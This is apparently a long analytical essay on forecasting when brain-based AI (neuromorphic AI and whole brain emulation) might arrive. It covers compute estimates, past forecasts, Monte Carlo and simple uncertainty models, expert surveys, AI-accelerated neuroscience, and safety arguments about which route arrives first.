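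Cotra pointed out that 10^24 operations cost only about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough to build a transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. Byrnes disagrees in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep networks, which people could understand but haven't yet found. In that case, no company could have run the algorithm, however little the computation cost.

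Byrnes also rejects Cotra's factor of 1,000. She based it partly on the amount of data that current networks need, but an algorithm that learned as the brain does should need about as much data as a person. She also cited the tendency of human technology to be less efficient than nature's. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate for ordinary computers. He thinks a well-written program should need less than 10^24, just as a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating a pocket calculator's transistors.

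This is convincing if we accept his assumptions. But training would take little computing power only once someone had found the algorithm, and finding it would also use computing power on failed attempts. Byrnes expects one or two full-length training runs to be enough, along with many small experiments. He cites GPT-3, which he believes its developers trained at full size only once, after using smaller models to choose its settings. That seems optimistic for an unfamiliar algorithm, because its developers would first have to learn whether small versions predict how large ones behave. If the brain's innate training signals matter as much as Marblestone thinks, some mistakes in copying them might show up only after the equivalent of years of childhood.

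A thousand full upbringings would take 10^27 operations. They could also take a long time, because a mind that learns from experience has to have some of its experiences in order. DeepMind used 10^23 operations in 14 days to train AlphaStar, a program that plays a video game. At that pace, one upbringing of 10^24 operations would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than a real child's. Byrnes thinks better hardware and programs could shorten this. Faster chips would help much less if the program had to learn mostly by handling real objects with a robot, which he considers unlikely.

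### The machines of 2026

Computers have improved about as fast as Bostrom expected. He predicted that the best supercomputers would pass 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the first mark by 2005, and Fugaku had passed the second by 2020.

AI data centres are now far ahead of both. The research group Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with computing power equal to 1.475 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts each H100 as about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the site's theoretical peak is about 2.9 × 10^21. Real programs run below this peak, and some brain models may need more than 8 bits of precision.

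| What the program computes | Operations a second | Colossus 2's peak, compared with this | Total for a 30-year upbringing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec's scaled-up retina | 10^14 | 29 million times as much | 10^23 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 2.9 million times | 10^24 |
| Bostrom's 1997 estimate | 10^17 | 29,000 times | 10^26 |
| Simple spiking neurons, every time step | 10^18 | 2,900 times | 10^27 |
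| Biophysical compartments | 10^22 | 29% | 10^31 |
| Compartments with their chemistry | 10^25 | 0.03% | 10^34 |

Training runs have grown just as quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the lifetime anchor. The largest known run in a 2026 Epoch AI summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times the computation of a human upbringing at Carlsmith's rate. This figure is uncertain because Epoch AI worked from vague public statements by Grok's developer, xAI. It may also be out of date, since a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 in May.

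Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic. An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per synapse, Moravec's assumption, a brain with 100 trillion synapses needs 100 terabytes, as much as 1,250 H100s hold. If Colossus 2 has memory in the same proportion, it could hold about 1,200 separate brains, far fewer than the 2.9 million its processing speed would allow. That is still plenty for testing brain-like algorithms. If the chips could exchange signals fast enough, running all 1,200 at 80 times real time would use about 3% of the site's peak processing speed and complete 1,200 upbringings in 140 days.

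For estimates up to about 10^18, the hardware for both running and training a brain already exists. Builders still lack the right algorithm, but if they had it, they would have enough computing power to get many details wrong and try again.

For biophysical models, this is only partly true. Colossus 2 would run one human brain at less than a third of real speed, so a 30-year upbringing would take about a century. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026, yet the largest site it lists as planned for January 2028 would reach only about 7 × 10^21 operations a second. The world as a whole has enough chips, but they are scattered across many sites and in use for other work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total in January at the equivalent of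 more than 15 million H100s, or about 3 × 10^22 operations a second.

No existing hardware could run a brain model that includes the cell's chemistry. Reaching the required 10^25 operations per second would take about 3,400 sites like Colossus 2. At that site's present efficiency, their computers would draw about 4,300 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use. No foreseeable computer could track every molecule.

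Today's hardware is therefore sufficient only if most of the brain's detail doesn't matter, which is still unsettled. Builders who hope to avoid needing a theory by copying everything are the most likely to find that today's machines aren't powerful enough.

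## How the date has been forecast, and why forecasts fail

In 1997 Bostrom asked when neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for engineers to build human-level AI on the same principles. He answered, "A wild guess: something like fifteen years", which meant about 2012. He thought engineers would need only the brain's basic principles, mainly its learning rules and the structure a newborn starts with, understood well enough to program without modelling real cells. His reasons were that computational neuroscience had barely existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were on the way. He also thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that "we are not very far from knowing what these rules are".

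Computers then improved about as fast as Bostrom expected, but neuroscience didn't. In 2012 nobody knew how the cortex identifies which connections caused a mistake, and the experiment that found opposite teaching signals in neighbouring cortical cells dates from 2025. Krizhevsky's image classifier was a breakthrough in 2012, but he trained it with backpropagation. Bostrom had written that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises steeply with size. Krizhevsky's network had about 650,000 units. Bostrom also objected that backpropagation needs the right answer for every output unit, which is seldom available in the real world. Language models are trained to predict the next word of a text, so the text provides the right answer.

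By 2012, neuroscientists hadn't supplied the missing principles that Bostrom was waiting for, and the changes since 1997 were mostly in processors and data. We could still count 2012 as a correct forecast because layered networks are an idea from the brain, but engineers had known about them long before 1997.

His later statements were more cautious. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. In his 2009 essay for Edge, he wrote that human-level machine intelligence might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that we should take each possibility seriously. Almost no arrival date could prove this forecast wrong, but it fairly described what anyone knew.

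### Dates from Markram, Kurzweil and Legg

When the Blue Brain Project began in 2005, its leaders aimed to build an accurate software copy of a 10,000-neuron column of cortex within two or three years. They announced a column of about that size in 2007, so by their own account they met the date. But the detailed reconstruction of rat cortex did not come out until 2015.

Markram's dates for larger brains were much less successful. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that in 2009 he said of a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". Ten years later his project hadn't simulated even a whole mouse brain in that detail, and it closed in 2024 without simulating a human one. The summary of Markram (2012), a magazine article on simulating the brain, gives a vaguer forecast that covers nearly every possible outcome. The forecast was that by 2020 a simulation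 might capture how one cell works, or possibly how an entire brain does.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that there would be "effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s". He expected these to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought computers would pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if judges who chat with it by text can't tell it from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model side by side. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the test requires much longer interviews, so it is still open, but his date for the ability looks good. He was wrong about where the ability would come from, because GPT-4.5 learned from text and owes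 very little to brain research.

Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg also expected computers capable of 10^18 operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The fastest supercomputer that year, Fugaku, reached less than half that speed.

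Legg has kept his date of 2028, but he now distinguishes two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He gives a 50% chance by 2028 to minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His central estimate from 2009 may prove right if it was about minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI, he now expects it a few years later than that estimate, but still within his original interval.

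Kurzweil and Legg have done better than Bostrom and Markram partly because they made easier forecasts. They predicted when machines would have certain abilities, and such a prediction comes true if any method produces the ability in time. Bostrom's guess required neuroscientists to make particular discoveries by a particular year, and Markram's forecast required a working model of the brain.

### A simulation of emulation dates

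Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, calculated a distribution of dates for human brain emulation. In a Monte Carlo model, a program repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown and calculates the result. Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios.

In each run, the program picks a level of detail that an emulation might need. It draws this from a bell curve centred on detailed electrophysiology, which is close to the level of Blue Brain's biophysical models, and looks up the computing power required in the 2008 roadmap. It then draws a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, giving each factor of ten an equal chance, and uses a curve fitted to past prices to estimate when that budget will buy enough computing power.

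Serious work on scanning starts in a random year within the next 30. Perfecting the scanner takes about 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The neuroscience needed to turn scans into a running model starts at the same time, but Sandberg gave its duration a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation has to wait for whichever comes last:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

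Suppose that in one run hardware is ready in 2055, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2065. The run's date is then 2065, the latest of the three, so a better scanner would not change it.

Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves, which level off at some limit, to two sets of historical data on computing. He also tried an exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Computing data and curve | Median date | Middle half of dates | Runs in which hardware never suffices | Most common last obstacle |
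| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and Magee's data, S-shaped | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% | Hardware, 56% |
| Nordhaus's data, S-shaped | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience, 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | None, given enough time | Hardware |

The dates exclude runs that never succeed. In the second version, more than half of all runs never succeed, so including them would leave no median date. In the main version, including them would move the median to around 2070.

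Discussing an earlier version of Sandberg's model in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objects that the S-shaped curve makes the cost of computing stop falling permanently by about 2040. He finds it very implausible that artificial computing would stay more expensive than growing brains for the rest of history. This is a strong objection to the runs that never succeed. But replacing the S-shaped curve with an exponential, while keeping every assumption about brains the same, moves the median 51 years later, because the exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000.

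The budget limit also looks outdated. The largest AI data centres now cost tens of billions of dollars, though nobody has offered to spend that much on an emulation. A larger budget would make the forecast date earlier only in the runs where a lack of hardware causes the delay.

The model is least informative about neuroscience. Sandberg calls this "the hardest part to estimate" and doubts that anyone can estimate it. We would predict how long a project will take by comparing it with similar ones, but we won't know which projects are similar to this one until we have largely worked out what the problem is. The 30-year spread is his own guess, and he warns that the whole result is in many ways a combination of his guesses. The model is still useful because it makes those guesses explicit and shows how much each one matters.

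### Knowledge needed, divided by the pace of discovery

A much simpler formula shows why the guess about neuroscience is so hard to improve. If K is the amount of knowledge still missing and r is the amount that researchers gain each year, the wait is

T = K / r

Suppose our best estimate of T is 30 years. K could be ten times larger or smaller than we think, and r three times larger or smaller, where each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Suppose also that the two errors are independent and lognormal, which means that they follow a bell curve when we measure them in factors instead of in years. A factor of ten is 1 on a scale of powers of ten, and a factor of three is 0.477. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

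√(1² + 0.477²) ≈ 1.108, and 10^1.108 ≈ 12.8

The 90% range for T therefore runs from 30 / 12.8 to 30 × 12.8, or roughly 2 to 385 years. The wait has a 24% chance of being under ten years and a 22% chance of being over a century. The average wait is about 100 years, more than three times the median, because a few very long waits pull it up.

| Uncertainty in K | Uncertainty in r | 90% range for the wait |
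| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold | Threefold | 2 to 385 years |
| Tenfold | None | 3 to 300 years |
| Threefold | Threefold | 6 to 142 years |
| None | Threefold | 10 to 90 years |

Measuring the pace of research perfectly would hardly narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from K, which could probably be wrong by more than a factor of ten in either direction. Bostrom thought that two or three learning rules might be enough, while Marblestone suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of training signals. Neuroscientists also disagree about how finely a model must represent the brain, and counting neurons doesn't settle the question. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes more than 25 years of attempts to simulate a worm with about 300 neurons, yet simple models of the fly's far larger brain now predict the fly's behaviour better than the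 worm models predict the worm's.

Researchers can't easily measure how much of K they already have, either. The scientists who sequenced the human genome knew that it had about three billion letters, so they could always say what fraction they had read. Neuroscientists can count papers, recorded cells and known molecules, but they can't tell from these counts how close they are to an explanation. In *Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008), a profile of Blue Brain, Markram himself said that neuroscientists were "literally drowning in data" and had virtually no idea how the details connect. Jonas and Kording's experiment on the microprocessor suggests that even complete data might not have helped.

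The abilities of brain-like programs might not be a good measure of progress either. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) compares a future brain-like AI with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch. Language models get many human abilities quickly by imitating human text, but a program that had to learn everything itself might look unimpressive until its designers had nearly finished. In that case, poor results would be weak evidence that the designers still had far to go.

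Progress also comes in separate discoveries at irregular times, which T = K / r does not account for. Suppose we know that exactly three discoveries are missing and that neuroscientists make one every ten years on average, at random times. The average wait is 30 years, but the 90% range is about 8 to 63 years. If only one discovery is missing and such discoveries come every 30 years on average, the range is about 1.5 to 90 years. So if only a few principles are missing, as Bostrom suggests may be the case, the wait would be shorter on average, but the date would still be unpredictable.

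Copying a working design could make the jumps larger. Katja Grace observed in the 2014 online discussion that most technology improves gradually, but that emulation would let people "steal" a finished design. If an advanced civilisation had left its machines in a locked room nearby, gradual progress at picking locks would one day produce a sudden leap in technology. Christiano replied that partial copies might give useful results first, leaving less to gain from a complete one. This seems more likely for neuromorphic AI than for emulation, because an engineer can use a single principle borrowed from the brain but may get little from half an emulated brain.

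People close to a discovery can also misjudge when it will come. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

The pace of research changes as well. If r grows at a rate g, the wait becomes

T = ln(1 + gK/r) / g

If r grows by 5% a year, a gap that would take 30 years to close at today's pace takes 18, one that would take 385 years takes 60, and one that would take 2 years still takes about 2. Growth therefore cuts off most of the long tail. But if r shrinks by 5% a year, perhaps because the easy discoveries come first, all future research adds up to only 20 years' worth at today's pace, and researchers never close the 30-year gap.

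Both kinds of change are plausible. Carboncopies calls the past decade's advances in mapping brain structure extraordinary, though recordings from living brains remain difficult to collect. Google's PATHFINDER, which greatly reduces human proofreading, didn't exist when earlier forecasters estimated the cost of a mouse connectome. General-purpose AI may speed up brain research further. But as the Human Brain Project showed, a large budget can go to work that brings a project little closer to its original goal. Forecasters who project the present value of r 30 years ahead assume that neither the tools nor the funders will change.

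Finally, people disagree about what would count as success. In November 2009 Modha's group at IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain and won a major computing prize for it. The model had about as many neurons as a cat's cortex, but Markram protested in an open letter that it was nothing like a cat's brain because its neurons were far too simple. A forecast of a simulated cat brain by 2010 would have been right by IBM's standard but wrong by Markram's. The date for neuromorphic AI likewise depends on whether deep learning already counts as neuromorphic.

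### What experts have expected

Some of the best early evidence of what AI researchers thought comes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organisers asked when we would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, with separate questions about its basic operations (mental steps) and its architecture (how its control is organised). Müller and Bostrom (2016) published some of the votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

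| Earliest date | Basic operations (89 replies) | Architecture (110 replies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | 6% | Not offered |
| Within 10 years | 12% | 11% |
| Within 25 years | 10% | 14% |
| Within 50 years | 21% | 22% |
| Later | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 21% | 14% |

The 18% who said that we would understand the basic operations by 2016 were wrong. The other answers varied so widely that the group as a whole predicted very little. About half expected us to have this understanding by 2056, and a fifth thought we never would.

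Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people in four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked which kinds of research might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while 42% chose algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience and 40% chose artificial neural networks. The survey took place around the time of Krizhevsky's result, and most of those experts didn't choose neural networks, the approach that has since made the most progress.

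Overall, 29% of respondents named whole brain emulation as a likely contributor, but the groups differed sharply. The share was 46% among people who had attended two conferences on general AI and its risks, and zero among the 29 people who replied from the 100 most cited AI researchers. With so few replies, support among such researchers could still be as high as about 10%. The first group had chosen to attend conferences on general AI, one of which Müller and Bostrom organised, so it probably included unusually many people who took emulation seriously. Neither group had special knowledge of how fast neuroscience would advance.

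Müller and Bostrom found no relevant connection between the kind of research people favoured, including the brain-based route, and the dates they gave. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040, but the average date was 2081 because a few very late answers pulled it up, as in the T = K / r example. They also mention that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked.

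Neuroscientists expect emulation to take much longer. In the 2024 survey behind *What are memories made of?*, the median respondent expected emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Respondents gave only about a 40% chance that anyone could create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain, even in theory. Between 7% and 12% of those invited replied, and the organisers paid them, so the sample may not be typical. Schons, who works on emulation, thinks an accurate fly or larval fish is possible in three to eight years, well before the survey's median date for even a worm. People who work on emulation know the methods better, but they also have more reason to hope. If someone funds the work, attempts to emulate a fly or fish should show within about a decade which group has the better judgement.

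Byrnes's forecast is narrower than most. In 2025 he wrote that he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years" for the brain-like AI he expects. To people who think this is too soon, he points out that deep learning was a backwater in 2012, and that large language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He doubts that it will take less than five years, mainly because of his own impression of how far researchers have got. He adds that it could take longer than 25, and that nobody knows.

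The top of Byrnes's range is only five times the bottom, whereas the top of the range from T = K / r was more than 160 times the bottom. Byrnes's range is narrower mainly because he thinks K is small. He holds that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that builders can ignore most of the brain's complications, and that the neuroscience literature already covers many of the details they might need. Someone who accepts these claims could reasonably accept his dates too, but someone who suspects that the brain's innate training signals are both essential and complicated has no reason to cap the estimate at 25 years. The history of deep learning can't settle the disagreement, because it shows that a field can move quickly once its central method works but offers little evidence about how long researchers will take to find that method.

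### Yudkowsky's case against dates drawn from biology

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the practice of estimating the brain's computing power, finding the year in which computers will match it, and treating that year as the date of human-level AI. One of his examples was Moravec, who calculated in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Yudkowsky took 2010 as Moravec's date for strong AI. Others read Moravec's book as giving a date closer to 2030, so his forecast isn't as clear a failure as Yudkowsky suggested, but the objection doesn't depend on this example.

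Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things. We can write the condition for building an AI as

C(t) ≥ N(k(t))

where C is the computing power available in year t, k is how much people know about building minds, and N is the computing power they need at that level of knowledge. People who understood intelligence very well could build a mind with less computing power than a brain uses, while people who understood nothing might have to rerun evolution. We have good graphs of C. We have no such graph of k, and almost no idea of the shape of N. Not knowing either one is enough to ruin the forecast, however carefully we extend the graph of C.

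He also denies that the brain's computing power is a natural value for N. A neuron can rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to react quickly can take only a few steps in sequence and must do a huge number of things at once. A chip can take a billion steps in sequence, and some calculations need far less work when done that way. This is a good reason to think that a program could need less computing power than the brain, but it doesn't establish how much less. The argument therefore weakens the old dates but can't be used to calculate a new one.

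Yudkowsky was responding to Cotra's draft report, which combined the lifetime anchor with several other biological comparisons. Her central forecast was the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander judges that date no longer plausible but defends much of the method. Yudkowsky had expected a new paradigm to upset the calculation. Alexander thinks none has appeared and that progress has come mostly from more computing power and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed.

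Alexander traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of how quickly better algorithms would make training more efficient. She expected an improvement of about 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%. She had relied on a paper about how much computation it takes to match Krizhevsky's 2012 network, by then an easy task, and had then lowered the rate further. She had also written that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Including growth in hardware and spending, effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected, which shortens the time needed for a trillionfold increase from about 22 years to about 12. When John Crox put the updated figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

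The biological comparisons mattered less than either side supposed. The highest and lowest largely cancelled out, and Alexander says that keeping only the comparison with the human brain, for tasks lasting hours to days, would barely have changed the result. He can't tell whether this was good design or luck. He also credits Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would probably arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because researchers would find something better.

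This reply works for the machine-learning route but is weak for the brain-based one. Cotra used the brain only to estimate how much training an ordinary network might need. Engineers can measure that network's computation, its cost and the efficiency of its algorithms, so Crox could find the wrong number and replace it. Nobody has comparable measurements over time of how much of the brain's method neuroscientists have discovered. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to forecasts like Bostrom's wild guess, which depend entirely on k.

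### Milestones that could narrow the range

Forecasters already have good figures for some parts of the problem. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, a halving roughly every three years. Reaching $1 by 2030 looks hard for mammals, since Schons puts the current cost for rodents at about $1,000. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that the fly's map took six years and that researchers expect a mouse's to take another 10 to 15. Schons thinks five is possible. The mouse estimates differ by a factor of three at most, because everyone is counting the same neurons, but they narrow only the date of the scan.

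A complete recording of a small brain's activity would be more informative. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) defines this as recording over 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain at once, with every spike visible. Nobody has yet done this in any animal. With such a recording and a wiring diagram from the same animal, modellers could find out how much of the activity they can predict and what they have to add to predict the rest.

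The next test would be to try the method on another species. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes five organisms that scientists use to judge progress: a worm, a larval zebrafish, a fruit fly, a mouse and a human. If modellers' rules for turning a fly's anatomy into working neurons also predict a zebrafish's activity with few changes, K is probably small enough for forecasters to start estimating it. If every new species needs a new set of rules, the number of neurons is the smallest difficulty, and dates for a human emulation should move later.

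Neuroscientists could also estimate how many mechanisms are still unknown from how often models fail for reasons that biologists already know about. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate the number of unseen species from how often new samples contain species already recorded. The researchers traced several failures of the 2026 model of the fly's brain and nerve cord to things that biologists already knew about, such as a missing electrical connection and a wrongly predicted chemical messenger. If most failures continue to have such causes, probably few mechanisms are still unknown, at least in flies. If models of mouse cortex keep failing for reasons that nobody recognises, K is larger than the optimists think.

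None of these tests would directly reveal how a mammal learns. The most useful milestone for that would be a rule that predicts, before an animal learns something, which of its synapses will strengthen and which will weaken, including synapses several steps away from the action. If an artificial network using this rule then needed far fewer examples than the same network trained with backpropagation on the same data, forecasters would have a brain-based method whose progress they could plot.

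## Which route arrives first, and what the order means for safety

As of late 2026, the machine-learning route is far ahead. Its models solve open problems in mathematics and help build their own successors, and no system modelled on the brain comes close to either. Machine-learning models still need much more data than a child does, and most stop learning when their training ends. But engineers have kept finding ways around such weaknesses without waiting for neuroscientists, so a company on this route will probably reach general AI first.

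The brain-based route may then have been too slow. It could also supply parts that other AI systems lack. If neuroscientists found out how brains keep learning without forgetting, engineers could add the method to a transformer, and the result would be partly neuromorphic even if its makers didn't call it that. AI could also revive the route by doing much of the neuroscience.

Investors are still funding brain-based AI. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its founders hope to find the brain's "core algorithm" and use it in models that learn continuously on very little power, according to a report relayed in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*. The sum is large for neuroscience but small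 compared with the cost of a leading AI data centre.

### AI that does neuroscience

AI has already transformed brain mapping. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that by 2021 biologists had mapped the brains of eight worms in two years, about forty times as fast per worm as the first map. Software now traces most neurons and sorts them into types, and Google's PATHFINDER removes much of the proofreading.

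Jain and Lichtman hope that AI will also fill in what the maps leave out. Researchers would record some of the neurons in a piece of tissue, map all of its wiring, and train a program to find the synaptic strengths that best reproduce the recordings. Jain and Lichtman would count a circuit as understood if a model could predict its activity and the effect of silencing particular cells. Such a model might be enough to build an emulation, but it could be as hard to explain as the circuit itself, which would not help an engineer looking for a principle to borrow.

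Language models can also identify plausible findings. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with altered results. The models picked the genuine one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. Research agents can do more of the research themselves. Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in 2025, reads papers and writes its own analysis programs for up to 12 hours. Outside scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate, but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. That weakness matters because the brain-based route needs interpretation most, though agents have probably improved since.

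The best evidence that AI speeds up research comes from an AI company, not a neuroscience laboratory. METR, an outside evaluator, had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

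This acceleration helps the machine-learning route directly, because a programmer can test a change to a model within hours and many of the tasks have clear right answers. Neuroscience experiments tend to take longer, and fewer of their questions have clear right answers. Even if neuroscientists also doubled their pace, that would only halve the wait, so the 90% range of 2 to 385 years in the earlier example would become 1 to about 190. To make the arrival much easier to date, AI would have to reduce the uncertainty about how much knowledge is missing, as well as speed up the search for it.

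### Steps that AI can't simply speed up

Suppose AI can do a fraction f of a project s times as fast but can't affect the rest. A project that would have taken T years now takes

T′ = T(1 − f + f/s)

If analysis, theory and programming make up three quarters of a 20-year project, and AI does them ten times as fast, the project takes 6.5 years. With infinitely fast AI it would still take five years, because somebody has to train the animals and prepare the tissue.

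Some of these steps can't go faster than the biological processes they study. Wright and colleagues' mice needed two weeks to learn to press a lever, and better software for analysing the recordings wouldn't have made them learn sooner. Microscopes that can resolve every synapse destroy the tissue, so each sample shows a single moment. To see how synapses change over days, researchers need many samples or a coarser method that works in living animals.

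A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates how long human emulation would take if superhuman AI already existed and did all the intellectual work.

| Step | Time | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of cultured neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Scanning a mouse and checking the emulation's behaviour | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
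| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, so together they take 7 to 20 months. More money could shorten the scan by buying more microscopes, but it can't speed up the chemistry. By the memo's estimate, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes and a three-month scan about 64,000, and nobody yet makes this kind of microscope in such numbers. The memo's calculations are rough, were made with help from the AI model Claude, and assume that few things go wrong. If researchers scan a human brain and then discover that they needed to label another protein, they can't scan that brain again.

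Schons also doubts that gains from AI will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another. But his argument applies more to emulation than to neuromorphic AI. Someone who wants to borrow a learning rule from the brain can propose thousands of candidates and test them on graphics processors without animal experiments. AI can speed up that work a great deal, and neuroscientists have already published far more data than anyone has explained. So fast AI research probably widens neuromorphic AI's lead over emulation, which makes an old worry about the order in which the two arrive more serious.

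### Bostrom's coupling argument

Emulation and neuromorphic AI need many of the same tools and discoveries, but emulation needs more of them. Bostrom concludes that people trying to build an emulation may get neuromorphic AI first. In *The Conversation*, he predicted that the work would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

Bostrom thinks this would be a bad outcome because people can build neuromorphic AI without fully understanding it. He compares such a builder to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. A student who works out the answers from first principles is more likely to know why they are right, and a designer who understands why an AI works has a better chance of predicting what it will do as it grows more capable. He objects to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs on enormous computers, for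 the same reason.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of the relevant part of Bostrom's book, promoting emulation looks better to someone who worries less about neuromorphic AI and doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI without help. It also looks better if emulation and designed AI are likely to arrive close together.

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the coupling argument further. It argues that a complete human emulation would be very valuable, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would do harm, because AI companies could use partial results, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over days. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their measurements with machine learning. Training a component to be useful is easier than training it to be accurately human, so they might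 build something that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then drifts into an unfamiliar kind of intelligence. Keeping the whole project secret until the end seems unrealistic, since staff move between employers and even the news that a method works helps competitors.

Little has spilled over so far, which the essay attributes to how little neuroscientists have worked out. That is plausible, but it means the record can't be evidence for or against the argument until someone gets much closer to an emulation.

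The size of the danger depends on what the brain's learning rule is. If it is a rough version of backpropagation, publishing it would give AI companies little that is new. But if it lets a machine learn as much as a person from a childhood's worth of data, companies could immediately run it on data centres with millions of times as much computing power as Carlsmith's best guess for a brain. They would have little time to study a weak version before someone built a strong one.

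### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth turns these comparisons into a J-shaped graph of expected safety against likeness to the human brain. AI that programmers design from the ground up is on the left, neuromorphic AI is at the low point in the middle, and emulation is on the right. Safety falls at first because brain-like systems are messier and so harder to align with the values their builders choose. It rises steeply near the right-hand end because a close enough copy of a person already has human values.

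Eth gives no equation, but a simple one shows what the shape depends on:

S(x) = a − bx + cxⁿ

Here x is the likeness to a brain, from 0 to 1, and S is the expected safety. bx is the safety lost to messiness, and cxⁿ is the safety gained from human values. With b = 4, c = 10 and n = 8, safety falls until x is about 0.65, then climbs to 6 points above where it started. With n = 1 safety never falls, because the gain from human values grows steadily and outweighs the messiness from the start. So the claim that neuromorphic AI is the worst of the three depends on human values appearing mostly when the likeness to a brain is close.

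Byrnes's division of the brain gives some reason to expect this. An engineer could copy the cortex's learning algorithm, which would make a system capable, and leave out the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make people care about each other. But language models, which barely resemble brains, have absorbed a great deal of human moral thinking from text. So a machine can learn what people value without resembling a brain, though this doesn't guarantee that it will act on those values.

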